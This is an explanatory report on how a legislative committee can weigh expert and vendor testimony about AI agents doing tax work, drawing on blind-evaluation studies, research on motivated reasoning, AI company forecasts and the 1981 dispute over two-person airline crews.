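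A clerk then removes names and file data, puts both returns into the same template and shuffles them. Before anyone sees a return, the accountants' society and the vendor agree on the judging criteria, such as errors that change the tax owed. Otherwise, a judge could later choose criteria that favor the side she wants to win.

After marking each pair, the judges guess which return came from the agent. Random guessing gets about 50 out of 100 right, and seldom more than 60. If the judges get 80 right, they may have recognized the agent's style, in which case the test was not blind. But a judge who thinks AI is bad at tax will guess "agent" for whichever return she marked lower, so she will also beat chance if the agent's returns really are worse. The staff should ask the judges how they identified the agent. "It missed the loan" suggests a guess based on quality, while "it starts every note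 with the same phrase" suggests the judge recognized the style.

At least two judges should mark each return, because the committee can learn little about the work from scores that depend heavily on the judge. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading, since judges can often agree by chance. Two judges who each pass 90% of returns at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often report *kappa*, which is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

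### Professionals judging work from their own occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, ran blind comparisons of AI and human work in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into tasks, which took an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, other members of the same occupation read the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human work. In OpenAI's later results, the top model reached about 74%.

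The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the files but left the style alone, since changing it would have changed the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Some judges could have recognized a model's work and marked it down to protect their occupation, but that would make 74% an underestimate. The judges' reasons also suggest they were responding to real faults. They most often preferred the human's work because the model had not fully followed the instructions, which anyone can check against the request. Two judges agreed 71% of the time, so one professional's verdict on one piece of work is weak evidence, and the average over hundreds is much stronger.

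*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) goes further to hide who produced each piece of work. It extracts the content through a shared process and masks the source before giving it to an AI judge. Three AI judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time. An AI judge has no fees to lose, but it may favor its own output, so a committee shouldn't assume it is neutral.

Some newer scores that use these tasks compare models only with each other. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted the tasks and rates models with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual chess scale means Astra would win about 44% of match-ups between them. That helps a buyer choose between the two models, but it doesn't show whether an accountant would prefer either model's work to a colleague's.

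The original tasks also leave out much of what the accountant described to the committee. Each request includes the full context, and nobody has to talk to a client or work out what the client forgot to say. GDPval addresses only one of the five claims in her testimony, the one about how well AI does a defined task.

### Translators judging sentences and documents

The amount of context judges see can change whether they rate human or machine translation higher. In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Their bilingual judges had scored one sentence at a time.

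Later that year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to compare the system's output with human translations. The translators showed no significant preference on accuracy of meaning when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human translations when they saw whole documents. Judging sentences in isolation can miss errors such as translating a company's name one way in the first paragraph and another way in the fourth.

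The translators' jobs were at stake whether they were judging sentences or documents, so that stake can't easily explain why the preference appeared only with documents. Antonio Toral and colleagues also re-examined Microsoft's claim in 2018 and found that professional translators told human and machine work apart better than non-experts did, and agreed with one another more. They also found that the original test was flawed because part of its Chinese text had been translated from English. On text first written in Chinese, the machine fell short of human quality.

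These tests don't show how well a 2026 model translates, but the same mistake is easy to make with tax returns. Judges who see one year's return at a time won't notice that the agent treated the same van differently in two consecutive years.

### Writers and general readers

The strongest evidence that an interested group can judge AI on its merits comes from fiction and literary nonfiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three AI models and writers with master's degrees in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 trained writers, who had also written the human passages, and 516 college-educated general readers judged unlabeled pairs of one human and one AI passage. No writer judged their own work.

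In one version of the experiment, the AI models worked from instructions and examples. In another, the researchers first *fine-tuned* ChatGPT, which means they trained it further, using an author's complete works. The table shows how often each group preferred the AI passage for writing quality. The middle column is calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author's books |
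|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | About 27% | 58% |
| General readers | About 57% | 70% |

The same kind of judges, with the same careers at risk, preferred the AI once it wrote better, so something in the earlier passages must have put the writers off. If we saw only the middle column, we might suspect them of protecting their jobs.

The trained writers may have noticed clichés that general readers missed, which would be knowledge, or they may have recognized the passages as AI and voted against them, which could be interest. Software that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the passages AI wrote from instructions and only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The more strongly a passage scored as AI, the less the trained writers liked it, but general readers did not mark such passages down. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that stylistic features, mainly the density of clichés, accounted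 for about 16% of this effect among the writers, so recognition could explain much of the rest.

The trained writers also agreed with one another about the quality of the earlier passages far more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. This suggests that the trained writers were applying a shared standard, but it doesn't prove that they know more, because judges who all recognize and dislike AI writing would also agree.

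### Scientists judging AI peer reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI peer reviewers of scientific papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours marking 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by the journals' own reviewers and others by three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by the evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But 92.3% of the best human reviewers' criticisms were correct, compared with 86.2% of GPT-5.2's.

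This test was not blind, because the marking sheet identified the AI reviewers as AI and their criticisms came in a rigid format that the human reviews lacked. The scientists could have marked AI down to protect their own role, but GPT-5.2 still came out ahead, so any such bias was too small to reverse the result.

Bias may have affected the scientists' overall verdicts, though. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human one only 48.6% of the time. An overall verdict leaves more room for bias than a question about whether one criticism is correct. The scientists may also have preferred the human reviews for their thoroughness, because those averaged nine criticisms while the AI models could make at most five.

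Some of the scientists' comments show doubt that comes from knowledge. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not giving enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. An expert replied that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep those details within their collaboration and aren't expected to publish them. A reader from outside the field would probably have found the AI's criticism reasonable. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air pollution paper had not corrected a known bias in its climate models. The expert pointed to lines 489 to 496, where the paper describes the correction. Anyone can check those lines, whatever the expert stands to lose. A committee with no time for a blind comparison can at least ask a professional who criticizes AI's work to point to specific evidence that others can check.

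Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard also ran a blind study of the same task. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they took 134 reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on papers before submission, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. Three former journal editors compared ten pairs of reviews without knowing the source of either, and preferred the AI's in a large majority of their 30 judgments. That is a small sample, but former editors have less personal stake in the result than working reviewers. King also directs the institute that runs the service, so the result goes against at least one of his interests.

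The larger part of the study used GPT-5.5 as the judge so that no model graded work from its own developer. AI judges tend to favor their own output, according to research that Kim and colleagues cite. The judge compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times, so a bias toward whichever review came first could not decide the result.

### Epoch AI judging its possible replacement

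AI did much worse when Epoch AI tested it on Epoch's own work. None of the six models that Hong tried in November 2026 met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Staff graded the work by hand. Hong and colleagues describe no attempt to hide which work came from a machine in their summary of the October round, so it is safest to treat these grades as unblinded. The staff were grading AI's attempts at their own jobs, so both interest and knowledge could have lowered the scores.

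Knowledge explains some of the low marks. Anyone who reads the logs of GPT-6 Astra's failed pilot experiment can confirm that its own limit caused the missing answers. Epoch also published a cluttered chart by Claude Fable 5.1 next to a designer's clean version, and a skeptical reader could cover the captions and ask colleagues which they prefer. Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher who tried to automate his own job in February, found that AI failed every task he gave it, but he also forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Someone marking AI down just to protect his job would have little reason to add that forecast.

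The choice of tasks also affects the result. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. This is reasonable for a group that wants to track what AI still can't do, but a finding that no model met the standard then partly reflects which tasks remain, and blinding the judges would not fix that.

### Changing only the label

Researchers can measure the effect of knowing the source more directly by showing people identical work and changing only the label. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, but physicians from specialties with less expertise in X-rays did not.

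Self-interest would produce this result, because AI that reads X-rays threatens radiologists more than emergency doctors. But the radiologists also knew more about X-rays, and perhaps more about how earlier software had failed. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the group with less at stake was also less skilled. Although the radiologists had a lower opinion of advice labeled "AI", physicians in both groups made worse diagnoses when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried.

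For *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Haiyang Yang and colleagues asked 276 clinicians to rate a doctor in a short scenario. The clinicians rated the doctor's skill lower if he relied on generative AI, though the drop was smaller if he used it only to check his own conclusion. A doctor who depends on AI to make decisions might really be less skilled, so the lower ratings aren't necessarily a sign of bias.

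People and AI models with no career to protect also prefer writing labeled as human. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin, in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), showed 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau alongside GPT-4's versions, sometimes with the labels swapped. Attributing a passage to a human raised preference for it by 13.7 percentage points among the people and 34.3 among the AI models. So if an accountant gives work a lower score when it is labeled "AI", we can't attribute the whole drop to concern for her fees. We need to know how much lower the score would be from someone like her who had no fees to lose.

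### A worked example

Suppose 400 people rate the same AI-prepared tax return from 1 to 10. Half prepare returns for a living. The other half are auditors at the tax agency who know the subject equally well and, we assume, lose nothing if the bill passes. A random half of each group sees the label "prepared by AI" on the return, and the rest see no label.

| Group | No label | Labeled as AI | Drop |
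|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Auditors with no stake | 6.1 | 5.8 | 0.3 |

The label lowers the auditors' score by 0.3, perhaps because they suspect that an agent makes mistakes they can't see on one return. It lowers the practitioners' score by 1.0, and the extra 0.7 is an estimate of the effect of their stake. The two groups give the return nearly equal scores when it is unlabeled, so there is no sign that practitioners see faults that the auditors miss.

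The committee can use this result without discarding the practitioners' opinions. If the practitioners have rated other returns knowing that AI prepared them, the staff could add 0.7 to those ratings.

Suppose instead that practitioners gave the return 4.0 without the label and 3.7 with it, auditors gave it 4.1 and 3.8, and business owners gave it 8.0 either way. The label would lower the rating by 0.3 in both expert groups, so the estimated effect of the stake would be zero. Everyone who knows tax would think the return was poor, and the committee should believe the accountants over their satisfied clients.

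A small experiment can't measure the stake's effect precisely. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, then 100 people in each of the four cells give a margin of error of about 0.6, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3. With 25 people in each cell, the margin would be about 1.2, and the committee couldn't rule out that the stake had no effect.

Several things could still mislead the committee:

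- Practitioners may know something about AI agents that the auditors don't, for example because they have spent a tax season repairing an agent's work. Part of the 0.7 would then be knowledge. The staff can ask those who marked the labeled return down which faults they expected, then look for those faults in a larger sample.
- Practitioners who saw no label may have recognized the agent's style anyway. Their score of 6.0 would then already include some bias, and 0.7 would be too low.
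- Participants who realize that the study is about bias may mark the labeled return generously to look fair. Showing each person only one version makes the purpose harder to guess.
- The auditors may have a stake after all. If they expect the agent to make their own work easier, they may forgive it too much, and the 0.7 would partly measure their bias.
- One return may be unusual. The staff should repeat the test with others, including some that accountants prepared but that carry a false "AI" label. If the label lowers those scores by just as much, people are reacting to the word and not to anything the agent did.
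- Every judge may miss the same error. A return that practitioners and auditors both rate highly can still lead to a penalty two years later, so the staff should compare some of the ratings with audit results when they arrive.

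## Apply the same tests to AI enthusiasts

The product manager at the tax hearing is confident in his agent, but he could misjudge it as badly as the doubtful accountant does, and a committee can test his claims the same way it tests hers. He too may be prone to motivated skepticism, though the best-known experiments on it concern political opinions, and few participants had money at stake.

### Experiments on motivated skepticism

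*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports an experiment on 48 Stanford students, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighboring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither side had better evidence overall. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the study they agreed with 3.1 points above the other, and opponents favored theirs by 1.8 points. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed.

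The bias in the ratings has held up well, but researchers dispute whether people actually moved further apart. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online with 118 people, who favored the study they agreed with by 3.2 and 2.8 points and also reported moving apart. But the 1979 students had judged their own change of mind, and all of them had read both studies, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different mixes of evidence, both sides moved toward whatever the evidence supported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes people more extreme, but not often.

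Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, also criticized the 1979 measure, but they found polarization when they measured opinions before and after the experiment. They gave 262 students arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and told them to be objective and that they would have to explain the issue to others. Students who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. When asked to list their thoughts, students wrote far more about those arguments, and nearly all of it was hostile. When students could pick eight of 16 arguments to read, knowing only which organization each came from, the most knowledgeable third took 70% to 75% from their own side. That third also ended up with more extreme opinions. The least knowledgeable third showed little bias in rating arguments.

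Knowledge may therefore make an enthusiast more biased, because someone who understands how to test AI can find a fault in any test he dislikes. A committee should ask the product manager to estimate the agent's error rate before and after he sees a new result, because his complaints about a study's quality don't show whether it changed his mind.

Harsher scrutiny can also be reasonable. An engineer who has watched an agent prepare thousands of returns correctly should suspect a test in which it fails nine times out of ten. Taber and Lodge accept that a carefully formed opinion may deserve more trust than new evidence from an opponent. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue that apparent motivated reasoning about climate change may come from disagreement over which sources are credible. As with the accountant, the committee has to work out whether the enthusiast's doubt comes from self-interest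 or from knowledge.

He probably can't tell them. Pronin and Lin's *The Bias Blind Spot* described people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. Participants read descriptions of common biases, including the one in the death penalty experiment, and rated how strongly each affected them and the average American. In a 2021 replication, Chandrashekar and colleagues found that people rated themselves as less biased than the average American by about one standard deviation, a large gap. Unlike the original researchers, they found that people also thought they had fewer ordinary shortcomings, such as procrastination, but that gap was much smaller. Asking a witness whether his stock options affect his judgment is therefore nearly useless.

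### How enthusiasts explain away failures

Suppose the vendor runs its agent on 100 returns, and an automatic check passes 60 and fails 40. Eight of the passes contain errors the check missed, and eight of the failures are correct, so the agent's true score is 60. The product manager reviews only the failures, finds the eight good returns, and reports 68. An accountant who reviewed only the passes would find the eight bad ones and report 52. Both could defend every correction they made. Reviewing all 100, or a random sample of both passes and failures, would avoid this bias.

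Repeated attempts inflate the score even more. If an agent has a 60% chance of getting a return right on each independent attempt, giving every failure a second try raises its score to 84%, and a third raises it to 94%.

Enthusiasts also have standard replies to criticism, which are sometimes correct:

- **"She's afraid for her job."** This is relevant if the committee has only the accountant's word. To check, the staff can put her objection to the vendor's own engineers without saying who raised it. If they agree that the agent can't detect an undeclared loan, her motive doesn't matter.
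- **"They prompted it badly."** This is correct if a competent user would have given better instructions. The vendor can write its own instructions before it sees the test papers, and the staff can compare the results with those from instructions that ordinary preparers wrote. If ordinary preparers will be using the agent, their score is the better guide to how many mistakes clients will see.
- **"That was an old model."** This is often correct, and rerunning the test on the new model will settle it. If nobody has rerun it, the reply is only a forecast. The staff should ask the product manager which version, and what score, would convince him that the agent isn't ready. If he can't name any, he could give the same reply forever.

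A legislator can fairly give an old model's successes somewhat more weight than its failures, because successes go out of date more slowly. But someone still has to check that a reported success was one. The agent's correct but incomplete answer about Anna's condo would pass a test that looked only for false statements. A legislator can accept a success without an audit when anyone can verify it, for example by adding up a column of numbers. Otherwise, the staff should ask who chose the task, how many attempts the agent had, and whether anyone checked the result for omissions.

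### Accuracy claims and independent tests

LexisNexis advertised that its legal research assistant, Lexis+ AI, provided "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested it on about 200 legal questions. About 17% of the time, it said something false or cited a source that didn't support its answer. A rival product from Thomson Reuters did so about a third of the time. Both did better than GPT-4, which did so 43% of the time. The test was broader than the advertised claim, which covered only linked citations, and a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer. A lawyer who read "hallucination-free" could easily have missed that distinction.

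Epic Systems, a hospital records software company, told customers that its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Epic may have reported its figures honestly, since a tool can do worse at a new hospital and researchers can define the onset of sepsis in different ways.

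These products have changed since, and two bad cases aren't enough to estimate how often vendors exaggerate. Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 for company-sponsored medical studies is a better starting guess. It may be too low for AI, because a drug trial takes years, while a software company can run a test fifty times in a week and publish the best result.

### Users overestimate how much time AI saves

People without a stake in AI can also overrate it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,691 American adults doing small tasks, such as finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. In one of its three studies, some people predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks while a hidden timer ran.

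| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their own speed well but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. The actual time saved was too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easier version of each chore, AI made people about 10 seconds slower. Using AI didn't correct the mistake. In another of the studies, people who had to use the chatbot for two tasks were less likely to agree afterwards that working alone was faster. They also chose AI for 44.5% of later tasks, while people who had first worked alone chose it for 27.7%.

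People spent more time writing the prompt (48.7 seconds) than reading and using the chatbot's answer (37.6 seconds). They would still have to write the prompt for a smarter model, so enthusiasts would have a weak objection if they replied that the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model. A better objection is that none of the tasks would take more than five minutes unaided, so we can learn little from the results about a partnership return that takes a day. The results do show that a satisfied customer's estimate of the time she saved is poor evidence, so if the vendor brings testimonials to the hearing, the committee should ask for timed work.

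### Forecasts by AI company leaders

On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He said that within twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it. In the full transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), he adds that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make design decisions. He didn't say whose code he meant, but Fortune (2025) reported the prediction as "90% of all the code produced".

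The forecast was wrong about software as a whole. Google, which uses AI heavily, put its own share at over 30% in April 2025 and would have had to nearly triple it by September. The forecast did much better for Anthropic. In October 2025, Amodei said at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference that 90% was already true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. A year later, Anthropic reported in the filing for its share sale that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The filing deserves more trust than the speech, since the law penalizes false statements to investors, but it doesn't show when the share first passed 90%. It would be odd if the share had hardly moved during a year of much better models, so the two figures may count different things.

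Headlines can change the claim again. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) says that Claude writes 90% of Claude's own code, a narrower claim than one about all the company's code.

Even a correct percentage doesn't show how much human work AI has replaced. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand. It still does, but AI now adds 9,000 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would have paid for before. AI then writes 90% of the team's code without having displaced anyone. To learn about displacement, the committee would need to know how many hours programmers work and how they spend that time.

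Here are some other forecasts with dates.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk of xAI, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human, probably within two years | April 2026 | Missed, if it means better at everything: in November, no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | "May" makes it impossible to score strictly; Anthropic's own share was still reported as "over 90%" six months later |
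| Amodei, March 2025: Anthropic's models may reach its third level of danger that year | December 2025 | Largely came true: in May, Anthropic applied that level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution |
| Amodei, March 2025: models as intelligent as Nobel winners in many fields, doing any remote work | Two to four years | Not yet due; he gave it 70% to 80% |

Anthropic made the forecast about danger levels, defined the level, and decided when to act on it, so that success is weaker evidence than an outsider's test would be. Amodei also says that in 2019 he and his colleagues expected models to earn billions of dollars and help people write code within five years. Both happened, but he was recalling this in 2025, and people tend to remember their good predictions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper he co-wrote in 2020, is better evidence of foresight. It published curves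 showing how models improve with more computing power and data, and models kept improving as developers spent far more.

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". An error of that size is good for a ten-year forecast but bad for a forecast of three to six months. A legislator should trust him more on the direction of AI than on whether something will happen before the next session.

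More cautious forecasts need scoring too. In the same week as Amodei's forecast, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said AI would write 20% to 30% of code, not 90%. He gave no deadline, so nobody can mark him wrong, but Anthropic's figure shows that AI can write more than 30%.

### Are companies' warnings admissions or advertisements?

AI companies also warn the public about their own products. In January 2026, for example, Amodei published an essay on how AI "will test" humanity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings.

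Such a warning could be an admission against interest, since it may frighten customers and invite regulation. It could also be an advertisement, because AI that is powerful enough to endanger humanity sounds powerful enough to be useful to customers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reported that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win large business customers. Regulation might also hurt smaller rivals more than the company giving the warning. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, has accused Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, of thinking AI so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported that Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". Huang has an interest too, because Nvidia sells more chips if more companies build AI.

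When his interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations raised the cynical view that Anthropic's mission is marketing, Amodei cited decisions that had cost the company money. He said it had delayed its first model by about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, and had funded years of research into how models work internally, with no commercial return. Costly actions are better evidence of sincerity than essays, though this is his own account of what they cost.

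The committee can split the warning into two claims. "AI is very powerful" helps the company sell its product, so it deserves less weight, as other self-interested testimony does. "We may not be able to control it" is harder to explain as salesmanship, because few businesses want to buy software that its maker can't control.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences also helps. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers its shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the original filing closely and concluded that it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He also found that AI which improves AI is the core of the business plan. If talk of catastrophe attracted investors, we would expect more of it in the filing. This counts against the idea that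 the warnings are only advertising, though it also suggests that the company adjusts its emphasis to suit its audience.

Specific warnings are better evidence than dramatic ones. If the product manager says his agent is so capable that the state must license it, he is praising his product. The committee should believe him if he says it missed an undeclared loan on 12 of 100 returns, because that admission gives the accountant her best argument.

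### The reversal test

Telling people to be fair does little to correct these biases. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that asking people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Similarly, students in the lawsuit experiments became less biased after listing the weaknesses in their own case, but not after hearing about the bias.

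A legislator can apply this test by asking, "Would this study persuade me if its result were the opposite?" Suppose Yu and colleagues had found that AI saved people 55 seconds per chore. The product manager would probably not complain that GPT-4o was old or that the chores were trivial. The accountant, who likes the real result, might point out that adding 27 and 56 has little to do with preparing a partnership return. Whatever either would say about the reversed study applies equally to the real one.

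People who already know a study's result are bad at judging honestly how they would have reacted to the opposite one, so the staff can black out the results before circulating the study. Each legislator reads the methods and writes down how far a good result for the agent would change her estimate, and how far a bad one would, before seeing the results. The two numbers can differ, but she should be able to give a reason that doesn't depend on hoping the agent works. For example, if the vendor reported no errors in 10,000 returns, she should check the study more closely than if it reported 300, because perfect scores are rare in tax work.

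## Study earlier disputes between professions and machines

Before accountants, other professionals told governments that a machine couldn't do their work. Some of those disputes are old enough that we know how they turned out, so a committee can check who was right and whether anyone could have told at the time. For each dispute, its staff should ask who testified, what the witnesses stood to lose, what evidence existed besides their testimony, what the authorities decided, and what later experience showed.

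### The third person in the cockpit

Many airliners of the 1970s carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who looked after the engines and other systems. In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a new jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, objected. After an agreement with the union averted a walkout, President Reagan asked three people to review the decision within 120 days, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

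The three were John McLucas, a satellite executive, Fred Drinkwater of NASA, and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. None of them worked for an airline, a planemaker or a union. But McLucas had run the FAA, so he was judging a decision by his old agency.

ALPA and the flight engineers' union wanted a crew of three, while the planemakers and airlines wanted two. A crew of two could eliminate the engineers' occupation and save the airlines a salary on every flight. Each side's position had matched its interests for decades. At government hearings in 1947, every planemaker opposed a third crew member except Lockheed, which had designed its Constellation for three. The only airlines in favor were Eastern and TWA, which had committed to the Constellation.

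McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, acknowledged these interests but wouldn't dismiss either side because of them. They pointed out that pilots lose jobs if needless costs bankrupt an airline, and that planemakers lose sales if their planes crash.

For technical work they borrowed specialists, mostly from NASA and the Air Force, who "had no ax to grind". They held ten days of public hearings, with time set aside for rebuttals. They also rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights, with crews of both sizes, and tried the upcoming Boeing 767's systems in a simulator.

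### Accident data that each side had adjusted

Both sides presented accident statistics, and both made choices that helped their case. Boeing claimed that planes with two-person crews had the better record. ALPA objected that Boeing's three-person group included wide-body jets, which had more accidents. But in its own analysis, ALPA added propeller planes to the two-person group, which had more crew-related accidents than two-person jets.

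The FAA had also found fewer accidents with two-person crews, after removing accidents that the crew could not have influenced. When the task force applied the FAA's own rules consistently, it removed 50 more accidents. The accident rate for two-person crews was then slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

The specialists therefore started again from the raw records of 230 accidents on American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. They counted 74 as crew-related because investigators had listed a pilot or engineer as a cause or factor.

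| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Boeing could have quoted the first row and ALPA the last. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. Larger crews look safer in the last row partly because their flights were about twice as long. Most accidents happen near airports, so rates per departure are the fairer measure.

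Some of the other data supported the union. In a voluntary reporting system, two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude more often. In 37% of the near collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to avoid, the third member had seen the other plane first. But nobody had verified these reports, and the specialists often had to guess the size of the crew. Three-person crews also reported more near collisions per departure.

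McLucas and colleagues found the safety records of planes with two-person and three-person crews statistically indistinguishable, and concluded that the two-person planes were "at least as safe". Their data don't support a conclusion that strong. The published rates imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews, so the true two-person rate per departure could plausibly have been anywhere from half the three-person rate to almost 40% above it.

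They had other reasons to doubt the union, and a legislator could have spotted some of them without knowing how to fly. ALPA said the third crew member was needed to watch for other aircraft, yet it supported a cockpit in which the engineer sat facing sideways. It also said the skies had become too dangerous for crews of two, but it had raised no concern about other new aircraft that would fly in the same skies.

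### Pilots preferred the crew they knew

The task force reported, without giving numbers, that in conversation pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while pilots used to two-person crews tended to think they were. Since both groups belonged to the same profession, this suggests that a pilot's doubts can come from what she is used to as well as from fear for her job. But pilots whose airlines already flew with two-person crews also had less to lose from the decision.

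A committee could look for the same pattern among accountants by asking each one how long she has used an AI agent. If regular users are much less worried than those who have never tried one, experience may explain the difference. But accountants who distrust agents may also avoid them, so the best evidence would come from asking the same people how worried they are before and after a trial.

### The decision and what followed

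In July 1981 the task force unanimously decided that a crew of two was safe on the DC-9-80 and that safety did not justify adding a third member. But it also said ALPA had done a public service by raising safety concerns, and it took up many of them. It urged the FAA to give top priority to keeping aircraft apart, to consider adding working airline pilots to the teams that certify planes, and to protect crews from distractions. It also wanted airlines to train crews to notice when a colleague is incapacitated. The union had identified some real problems even though its remedy was poor, and a panel that voted only on the remedy would have missed those problems.

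Two-person crews then became standard on new airliners, and the flight engineer's job almost disappeared. Flying still became much safer. From February 2009 to January 2025, American airlines had no major fatal crash, despite carrying far more traffic than in 1981. This is strong evidence against the prediction that two-person crews would be unable to cope. It doesn't show whether three-person crews would have done even better, because hardly any were left for comparison, and planes also gained better collision warnings and more reliable engines. The crash that ended the run was a collision with an Army helicopter, the kind of accident ALPA had said a third pair of eyes might prevent.

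### Should one pilot fly alone?

The planemakers Airbus and Dassault have since asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other rests. The industry hoped this would ease a labor shortage, according to Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* (February 2023). At the time, the agency was considering allowing it as early as 2027.

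EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Dutch aerospace research center. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that in some situations nobody could show that these flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. They gave several reasons:

- A second pilot notices a colleague's incapacitation in about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulation study, and can ask questions if he seems confused. The sensors that the researchers examined were not accurate enough to match this.
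- No existing system can check all of a pilot's decisions as a colleague does.
- A pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, and is unlikely to wait that long before helping in an emergency.
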